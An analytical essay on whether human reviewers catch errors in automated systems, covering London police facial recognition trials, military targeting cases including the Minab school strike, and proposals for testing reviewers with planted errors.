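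Officers became more willing to reject alerts as the trials went on. They acted on all five eligible alerts in the first two deployments, at a shopping centre in Stratford, and all five were wrong. They first rejected an alert in the third deployment, in Soho. In the last four deployments, they rejected 16 of 37 alerts, and eight of the 17 people they stopped had been correctly identified.

### The presumption to intervene

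Fussey and Murray concluded that officers worked with a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street team while still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave the team time to find the person, but each time, officers went on to attempt a stop. During one deployment, staff adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match.

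For the last two deployments, in Romford, street officers had handheld devices that showed them alerts at the same time as the control room saw them. The devices also showed possible matches that scored below the system's threshold. The force intended them partly as a second check, but street officers never rejected a decision to stop someone, and they frequently overruled decisions not to. In one case, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. He was not on the watchlist. The control room judged the match not credible only after the stop had begun.

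Control rooms also judged correct matches to be wrong. On the same day, the staff rejected an alert on a person who was wanted, and street officers made an arrest only because they ignored that decision. In Soho, one officer was concluding from an apparent age difference that a match was wrong, but a colleague had already left the van to stop the man. The match was the only one that officers verified as correct that day. Giving the control room the final say would therefore have spared the boy but let at least one wanted person go.

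The layout of a site also affects how long reviewers have to consider an alert. In Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that anyone who triggered an alert walked past them within seconds. If the officers had stood further away, the control room would have had more time, but officers would have lost more people in the crowd.

Officers corrected all 14 mistaken stops by checking the person's identity, usually with a document or a mobile fingerprint scanner, so the check did not depend on facial resemblance. It is a much stronger safeguard than a second look at the pictures, but it protects people only after officers have stopped them.

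### The effect of base rates on a careful reviewer

Reviewers can do good work and still send officers after many innocent people. This invented example separates the reviewer's contribution from the software's. A camera scans 100,000 faces, including ten people on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of those ten and raises one false alert for every 10,000 other people. Let W be the number of wanted people who pass and O the number of others. The software detects a share d of the wanted people and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The reviewer keeps a share k of the correct alerts and rejects a share r of the false ones. Then:

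Share of stops that are correct = W·d·k ÷ [W·d·k + O·f·(1 − r)]

The last two rows of the table replace the invented false alert rate with one in 300,000, which is close to the rate the Metropolitan Police now reports.

| Invented setting | Correct stops | Wrong stops | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Reviewer rejects 60% of false alerts, keeps 95% of correct ones | 8.6 | 4 | 68% |
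| Reviewer rejects 20% of false alerts, keeps all correct ones | 9 | 8 | 53% |
| Better software, no reviewer | 9 | 0.3 | 96% |
| Better software, reviewer from the second row | 8.6 | 0.1 | 98% |

With the original software, the stricter reviewer prevents six wrong stops per deployment and misses about one wanted person every two deployments, which seems a good trade-off. With the better software, the same reviewer misses just as many wanted people but prevents only one wrong stop every five deployments. A force that improves its software therefore has to test its reviewers again, because their mistakes may start to outweigh the ones they prevent.

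### Current figures from London

Between September 2024 and September 2025, live facial recognition led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

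BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* adds that eight of the ten people were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. For the calendar year 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives 1,010 arrests and Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives 1,135, though the higher figure may include arrests from retrospective searches.

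These results are far better than those of the trials, but the software and its threshold probably explain more of the improvement than the reviewers do. The reviewers spared at most four of the ten people a stop, or 40%, compared with the 53% they may have spared in the trials. The trials used a threshold of 0.55, and all nine mistaken stops in Soho and Romford followed alerts that scored 0.60 or less. The force's present threshold of 0.64 would have prevented those stops, along with five of the eight correct ones. This comparison is rough, because scores from different versions of the software may not mean the same thing.

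Independent tests support the claim that the software has become more accurate. The National Physical Laboratory found strong results for algorithms from two suppliers, NEC and Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. But an older algorithm from a third supplier, Cognitec, showed disproportionate differences between demographic groups. These tests did not assess the officers who review the software's output. The data protection regulator's audit of the Metropolitan Police found that the force neither refreshes officers' training on live facial recognition nor officially records who has completed it, as Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports.

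Even accurate facial recognition software is of little use when very few of the people it scans are on a watchlist. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the system raised one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000 and led to no arrests from alerts. A human reviewer could at most have spared one person a stop.

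### The case for using the software

The police argue that the cameras find dangerous people who would otherwise remain free. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the cameras picked out a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. HMICFRS notes that retrospective searches give officers possible names within seconds and reduce the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. But the inspectors found that forces could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance, as Biometric Update reports.

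Without the software, police often depend on witnesses, who also make mistakes. The Post cites a register of American exonerations in which 986 cases since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness. Comparing that number with the fourteen wrongful arrests is unfair to witnesses, because the register covers more than three decades of convictions, while most of the known facial recognition cases date from 2019 or later and ended before trial.

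Police also often use facial recognition and eyewitness identification in the same case. If the facial recognition match is wrong, a lineup built around it can lead the witness to identify the same wrong person. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University, told the Post about witnesses in this position. Police can instead gather other kinds of evidence, as federal investigators did after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They used facial recognition along with phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

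## What human review has achieved in military targeting

A military reviewer has to find a mistake before the weapon hits, because a strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. In policing, an officer who stops the wrong person can still check his identity and let him go. Most of the evidence on how often military reviewers find mistakes in time comes from inquiries into disasters and from officers who spoke to journalists, so it provides little information about cases in which a reviewer removed a wrong target.

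### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for the signal that friendly aircraft send, received none, and fired in self-defence.

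The board found several causes besides the crew's actions. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

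Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, but the board criticised the system's largely automatic operation and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

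The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe a crew that overrode a correct identification. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, differs slightly. It found that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew still had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. One man wrongly linked it to a military transponder signal, others reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the crew took it for an F-14 fighter.

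Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

The crew of the *Vincennes* might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their system more, whereas the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. Training crews simply to trust the system or to doubt it would therefore prevent one of these accidents at the risk of causing the other. Both crews needed a quick way to test their first impression. This could have been a radio link between the Patriot crew and a headquarters that knew where the British jets were, and a display on the *Vincennes*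 that made the airliner's climb obvious.

### Lavender in Gaza

The two crews had minutes to react to something flying towards them. Reviewers of the Israeli army's lists of suspected fighters in Gaza reportedly spent even less time on each name, though they were not under that kind of pressure.

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, software that scored Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then approved the lists for wide use. Officers did not have to examine the data behind a name. One said he spent about 20 seconds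 on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking all 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take one person 206 hours and would remove only the women. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked a man because he had the same name as a fighter or used a phone that had once belonged to one. The check would not catch these errors. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of wrongful deaths.

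The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Both sides therefore agree that a person was involved before a strike, but they disagree about what that person did. The military's answer did not include the number of names that analysts rejected, which would help settle the disagreement.

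The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the army had also changed what officers could approve. An order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers authorise strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The army used up much of its pre-war target list within days and then adopted an unproven, AI-assisted way of finding new targets. It acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules but said it followed the law. A reviewer who applied the new rules correctly would have approved strikes that he would have had to refuse a week earlier. A study of how accurately reviewers identify fighters would not detect this change.

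### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 sources of data. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes.

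Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). But AI did not choose all 1,000 targets, and the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. A former senior defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) warned against assuming that AI had added the school to the list, since the school had probably been on it already.

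Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the statement at the start of a report. DefenseScoop notes that Cooper did not say which AI systems the command used. New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports that he repeated the assurance at a Pentagon briefing in April, saying "Humans are always in the loop in this process."

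Usually, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a three-star commander approves it, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. The Philadelphia Inquirer could not establish who approved the school as a target. Nobody has published how long the reviewers spent on the first day's targets or how many they rejected. Cooper's statement about who had the final say may well be accurate, but it doesn't cover what they checked.

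### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed it as a military target, according to an analysis in Just Security. By 2017, it had its own entrances and was walled off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Bloomberg reported that an American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main target database.

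The specialists who examine a target before a strike offer little protection against an outdated record if they all rely on it. If the record lists a building as a Guards facility, a lawyer will assess the strike on that basis, even if the building's use has changed. More reviewers would have helped only if one of them had looked at newer evidence.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The staff's mistake resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's flight simulator study, except that some staff seem to have relied on warnings that Maven may never have been meant to give.

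Cohen of CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated the intelligence on mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed sites until later. Some of the data for the opening strikes was more than ten years old.

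Both accounts could be true, because the staff who waited for Maven to flag a problem may not have been the commanders who saw the database warnings. Better software might help the staff, but it would not help a commander who sees a warning and approves the target anyway. Preventing such approvals would require a rule that blocks the target until somebody has checked it again.

The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No one from such a team reviewed the school, although these reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

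The public still knows about the investigation only second-hand. Cohen reports that investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, and a US official told him that the command then needed to look further because the failures went back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that defence officials intended to delay publication until after the elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

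Humanitarian law requires attackers to take every feasible step to check a target. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done so for the school, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### How many hours a review takes

Readers can roughly check any claim of careful review against the number of targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes each, the same work would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The last column of the table uses the rate three weeks into the war, when US forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

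| Assumed time per target | 1,000 targets | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | Reviewers for 500 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 | 32 |

The review times are assumptions, and nobody has reported how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran. The table also includes only one reviewer per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each needed half an hour per target, reviewing the first day's list would take 1,500 hours of work.

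A military planning a war could plausibly assign 63 reviewers, but doing so would reduce the savings that make the software attractive. CSET reports that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If those 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in one shift, they would have less than ten minutes for each. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, described a larger saving in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that 50 to 100 planners had worked for six months on about a thousand targets for the 2003 war, and that one person had now planned about twice as many in two weeks. Even working twelve hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was speaking about planning, and his company sells the software, so the figure is weak evidence about review. But a force that bought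 Maven for this kind of saving would have to decide how much of the saved staff time to use for checking targets.

Total hours still cannot show whether a review was adequate, because much of the work may have happened long before the final check. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, according to the Israeli military, the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists. If analysts have watched a missile base for months, the last reviewer may need only a minute, or perhaps even twenty seconds, to confirm that nothing has changed since the previous day.

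Earlier work on a target loses its value when the place changes. The New York Times (2026) reports that when DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery. The Intercept (2026) describes normal practice as including an assessment of the target and the civilians around it "as near real time as possible". In the Minab case, a reviewer could have reread the database entry for 30 minutes and learned nothing, but one minute with the 2018 satellite image might have led her to ask about the football pitch.

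How reviewers divide their time among targets also matters. In an invented example, a force has 500 hours to review 1,000 targets, of which 800 are isolated military sites and 200 are close to homes or schools. It could spend 30 minutes on every target, or it could use the same total time to spend ten minutes on each isolated site and 110 minutes on each of the others. The second plan would probably protect more civilians, as long as the force has sorted the targets correctly, which the school's old label would have made difficult.

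An investigator should therefore ask, for each target, when somebody last checked it against new evidence and whether that person could remove it from the target list. The hours spent on review are most useful for exposing impossible claims. If a commander says that two lawyers each examined 1,000 targets in detail in one day, the claim is false, because even working all 24 hours would have left each lawyer less than 90 seconds per target.

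### The military case for automation

Armed forces have serious reasons to give machines more of this work, the first of which is speed in defence. A rocket may arrive within seconds, and a crew that stops to discuss it may be killed before it decides. The Patriot's nine engagements in 2003 support this argument, as does the C-RAM gun, whose operator has hardly any time to judge. But the Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. Defenders can reduce that risk without losing time during an attack by tightening the criteria for a threat beforehand and telling the battery where friendly aircraft are flying.

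The argument from speed is much weaker when the target is a building. The attackers chose the date, and the school had stood in the same place for years, so they could have checked it months earlier or left it off the first day's list. The Trump administration did have a real reason to hit many targets at once, because it wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, with the war still going on, Cooper was warning that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites.

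Supporters of automation also point out that software does not get tired or frightened. Their best example is the *Vincennes*, whose crew seems to have misread accurate data because they feared an attack. People make such mistakes in slower operations too. In August 2021, US forces misidentified the target of a drone strike in Kabul and killed ten civilians. Software could plausibly prevent some of these mistakes. In Iran, however, the pressure came from an order to strike quickly, and it affected the people who prepared and approved the list. Software does not remove that pressure, and may add to it by producing targets faster than people can check them.

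In Ukraine, the main argument for autonomous guidance is jamming. A small attack drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, which the enemy often jams just before the drone reaches its target. Many newer drones let the pilot select a target on the video screen and then steer themselves for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A rule requiring an unbroken link until impact would therefore mean giving up a large military advantage.

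But in this design a person has still chosen the individual target. The pilot gives up the chance to break off in the final seconds if a child runs into view. The pilot gives up much more with a drone that searches for a new target after losing its link, and a higher hit rate does not show that the drone would pick the right target. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the Minab strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

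*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, but this does not prove that the software was the cause, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. The most ambitious claim for machine targeting is that it will spare civilians, because software can compare more evidence than any analyst and guide a weapon more precisely, but precision did not help in Minab, where the missiles hit the building on the target list.

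Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks militaries rarely get software that helps prevent harm because they rarely ask for it. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said these functions have already caught some anomalies. This is the most promising evidence that software can help prevent harm, but it comes from one unnamed source and does not show how many wrong targets the functions miss.

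To measure whether such software spares civilians, armed forces could compare similar strikes with and without it and find out who died, but they would need to investigate their strikes thoroughly. After a notable strike, analysts usually review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

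## Designing a review that can change the outcome, and testing it

Policies on human oversight usually require a person to review the system's output, but seldom require anyone to find out whether the review works. Green surveyed 41 of these policies in 2022, of which 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed American risk assessment software for criminal courts or child welfare. He found that none required an agency to test, before adopting a system, whether people could oversee it. The British regulator's newer draft criteria don't require this either.

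Green first objects that the evidence does not support the policies' assumptions. The seven policies that call for "meaningful" input suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the output, understand how the system works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Most reviewers can already disagree, but they often do so in the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Understanding the system may not help either. In one experiment Green cites, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

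Green's second objection is that a promise of human review makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame when it fails. COMPAS is software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man on a facial recognition match, their chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". He had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put the software into use, Green holds them more responsible than the detectives.

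He proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to write a report that justifies using it at all and gives evidence that the proposed human review works. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council has discussed it at a public meeting and approved it. An army could not publish such a report about its targeting software, but it could submit one to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

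A weak human check may still be better than none. In Michigan, fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong about half as often as the automatic ones. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors, and he does not want governments to let algorithms run without human oversight.

The reply is right about a system that will run whatever happens, as long as its reviewers stop more errors than they introduce. It is much less convincing when a legislature approves a system because review is promised, since the alternative is then not to have the system. A legislature should therefore keep a weak reviewer on an existing system while someone tests the arrangement, but should not count an untested reviewer as a safeguard when deciding whether to allow a new system.

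### Whether to automate, and where to put the person

**Deciding whether software should have a role.** Green would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, even if the software is accurate. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and software should help only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

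These questions can have different answers at different steps of the same case. Comparing the shop thief's face with a custody database needs little discretion, because two photographs either show the same man or they don't. Deciding whether to arrest him needs much more, for example if he turns out to be a child. A force could reasonably automate the search and leave the decision to arrest entirely to people.

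How far a match can be trusted also depends on the quality of the picture. The Federation of American Scientists describes a detective who got no results from a poor surveillance image, thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. A minimum standard for image quality would block such searches, and would have blocked the search that led to Christopher Gatlin. But police would lose some correct leads. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in the first five years they used it, and some of those probably began with a poor picture.

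**Reviewers should decide while a refusal can still change the outcome.** In New York, detectives send their images to a specialist unit, which can reject them before the search and reviews any matches afterwards. A refusal there does the suspect no harm, because no one has gone looking for him yet. In the London trials, the control room rejected the match on the schoolboy too late to prevent the stop. Withholding descriptions from street officers until the control room has decided would prevent this, but some wanted people would get away.

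If the enemy can jam the link to a loitering munition, the reviewer's only reliable chance to refuse is before launch, and the review has to assume that nobody will be able to call the weapon back. A right to request human intervention after a decision comes too late for anyone the munition hits. Green notes that even in civilian life, such a right relies on people who have already been harmed to start the process, and many lack the means or don't know they can.

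### What the reviewer should know, and when

**Reviewers should judge before seeing the output.** In experiments that Green cites, people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The West Point cadets, who seldom followed wrong advice, had also answered before seeing the advice.

For a retrospective search, the force can shuffle the candidates and hide their similarity scores until the examiner has recorded a choice or "no match". A live alert is harder to disguise, because the officer who receives it knows the software has found a match. The force could mix in pairs of faces that scored well below the threshold, so that an alert no longer implies the software found a match, but checking these decoys would leave less time for real alerts. For a target list, an analyst could look at recent images of a building and write down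 what it seems to be before seeing its label in the database. In Minab, an analyst might well have identified the building as a school from its painted walls and football pitch.

This step adds a few minutes to each case. The examiner also still depends on the software to choose the candidates, because nobody can search 250,000 mugshots by eye. Hiding the verdict doesn't help when a stranger closely resembles the culprit.

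**An arrest or attack should require independent evidence.** The Federation of American Scientists argues that people miss many of the errors that matching software makes. It therefore disagrees with a commentator who believes that a simpler rule, requiring "additional confirmation" before anyone relies on a match, "would probably do the trick".

Much depends on what counts as confirmation of a facial recognition match. Detroit police now need corroborating evidence before they can include a person found by the software in a lineup. Under New York's rules, a match is only a lead and does not justify an arrest. Police there still arrested the wrong man, Trevis Williams, after the victim chose his picture in a lineup. She had first described a man eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter.

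Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Rules should therefore require police to record the evidence against a software match as well as the evidence for it. The form might ask for the suspect's height, build and whereabouts, and for anything else that doesn't fit the match. Filling it in takes a few minutes, but the larger drawback is that some cases will stop for lack of other evidence even though the software was right.

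Before an attack on a building, independent evidence would be a recent observation that does not come from the record that put the building on the target list. Getting that observation takes up drones, satellites and analysts. Defenders facing an incoming rocket have no time for it, so they have to do the equivalent work beforehand.

**The second reviewer should not know the first one's verdict.** Under the AI Act's two-person rule, a police force has to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, who might otherwise follow it as readily as the software's.

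The table shows what a second reviewer can add under favourable conditions. Its numbers are invented and continue the earlier example of 900 right matches and 100 wrong ones, in which each reviewer approves 70% of the right matches and 20% of the wrong ones. It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of each other and of the system's mistakes.

| Invented arrangement | Right matches approved | Wrong matches approved | Examinations needed |
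|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 630 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 441 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 706 | 10 | 2,410 |

Requiring both reviewers to approve stops most of the remaining wrong matches but also loses another 189 right ones. Letting a third person settle disagreements gives better results than a single reviewer on both counts, but takes almost two and a half times the work. In practice, the gain would be smaller because some strangers look so similar that they would mislead all three reviewers.

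The first and second reviewers both have to examine every case. Sending the second only the matches that the first has approved would save work, but the second would then know the first's verdict from receiving a case. The third reviewer should not know who said what.

### Time limits, defaults and refusals

**Agencies should cap the number of cases each officer reviews per hour.** The number of officers an agency needs is the number of alerts multiplied by the minutes per check, divided by the minutes in a shift. For the invented border officer's 240 alerts, at ten minutes each, that is 240 × 10 ÷ 480, or five officers if none of them takes a break. An agency that can pay for only one has to raise the threshold until the system produces no more than 48 alerts a day, and accept that it will miss more of the people it is looking for.

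The evidence for any particular cap is indirect. Time pressure makes people rely more on automation, but the students who had no time limit on each list of faces still chose badly. An agency can find its own cap by giving reviewers the same planted errors at several speeds and noting when they start to miss more. Spatola similarly recommends evaluating whether people can realistically scrutinise outputs under the time pressure they face. The cap also has to hold on busy days, when a manager will most want to lift it.

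**The default should be no action when time runs out.** If nobody has approved an alert in time, the police don't stop the person, and if nobody has confirmed a target, the weapon doesn't attack it. In one trial deployment, London officers did the opposite and intervened whenever they disagreed about a match. Under that default, officers stop people when in doubt, and an overloaded reviewer leads to many such stops.

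An agency has to define "no action" carefully. For the flagged traveller, it could mean that the border officer ignores the alert and does the ordinary passport check. Some dangerous people will get through, and some drones that lose their link will fly home without attacking a real target. This default would be wrong for a gun that defends a base against rockets, because the rockets could kill people on the base. A commander can let such a weapon fire without a person approving each target if she limits it in advance to objects that move like rockets and keeps friendly aircraft out of the area.

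**A review should protect people who refuse.** Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice, which may prevent careless overrides but makes refusing harder than approving. Requiring an equally detailed reason for approving would remove that difference, though it would mean more writing. Managers should also leave the number of refusals out of performance ratings. A superior who overrules a refusal should have to sign and give a reason, so that the record shows who insisted on an arrest if it turns out to be wrong.

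This protection should not cover every disagreement with the software, because some make the outcome harsher, as when the American judges detained people against its advice. A rule could protect a reviewer who declines to act against someone, but require a reviewer who wants to go further than the software recommends to justify it to a supervisor. Protection also lets an overcautious reviewer reject nearly everything without consequences, and only a test that includes correct matches will reveal this.

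### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate doesn't show whether reviewers think for themselves, although agencies often cite it as evidence that they do. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 50. A reviewer who overrides a random 5% of cases without looking at them also overrides 50, but on average only 2.5 of those decisions were wrong and the other 47.5 were correct.

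| Invented reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct results spoiled | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The random reviewer nearly doubles the number of wrong results. The public would be better off with someone who approved everything.

Under some official guidance, regulators should consider an algorithm's decisions solely automated if people agree with it too often. Green objects that this encourages overrides without making them any better. He argues that if policymakers trust a system so little that they expect people to overrule it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

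Two other figures are more useful: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the spoil rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a spoil rate of 0%. The random one has 5% for both, so he is no more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one. Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in daily work nobody knows this. A force learns that a match was wrong only later, if at all, and it is especially unlikely to learn that a reviewer rejected a correct match.

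### Seeded errors and the airport precedent

A force can get around this problem by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and the system then tells them whether they were right. Agence Europe reported that a 2008 EU regulation set a minimum and maximum share of bags with such images and required regular updates to the image library.

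The planted images measure performance and also keep screeners in the habit of finding something, which matters because people miss more threats when threats are rare. They also give screeners feedback that the job would otherwise lack. In the EU, screeners who detect less than a minimum share of the images must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted images. Earlier studies had reported rates between about 80% and 90%. These rates are high for a dull task, but trained staff who knew that tests were coming still missed roughly one image in eight.

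Police software already has a crude version of this test. Axon sells a product that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. According to the ACLU (2024), departments can set it to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel, to make sure officers read the draft. *Reporting Live*, Axon's own account of the feature, says officers must remove these errors before submitting the report. But Axon's chief executive conceded that the company was "generally getting not-great feedback" on the feature from police agencies. Removing the squirrel also shows only that an officer read the draft, not that he would notice a plausible mistake, such as a mix-up over who started a fight.

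A tester can use facial recognition software to produce realistic errors. She runs a search with a photograph of a volunteer who is not in the database and keeps the highest-ranked match. That match is known to be wrong, and it has the kind of resemblance that misleads people. She also needs correct matches to measure the spoil rate, and she gets these from volunteers who have an older photograph in the database. Without them, a reviewer who rejected every case would get a perfect score.

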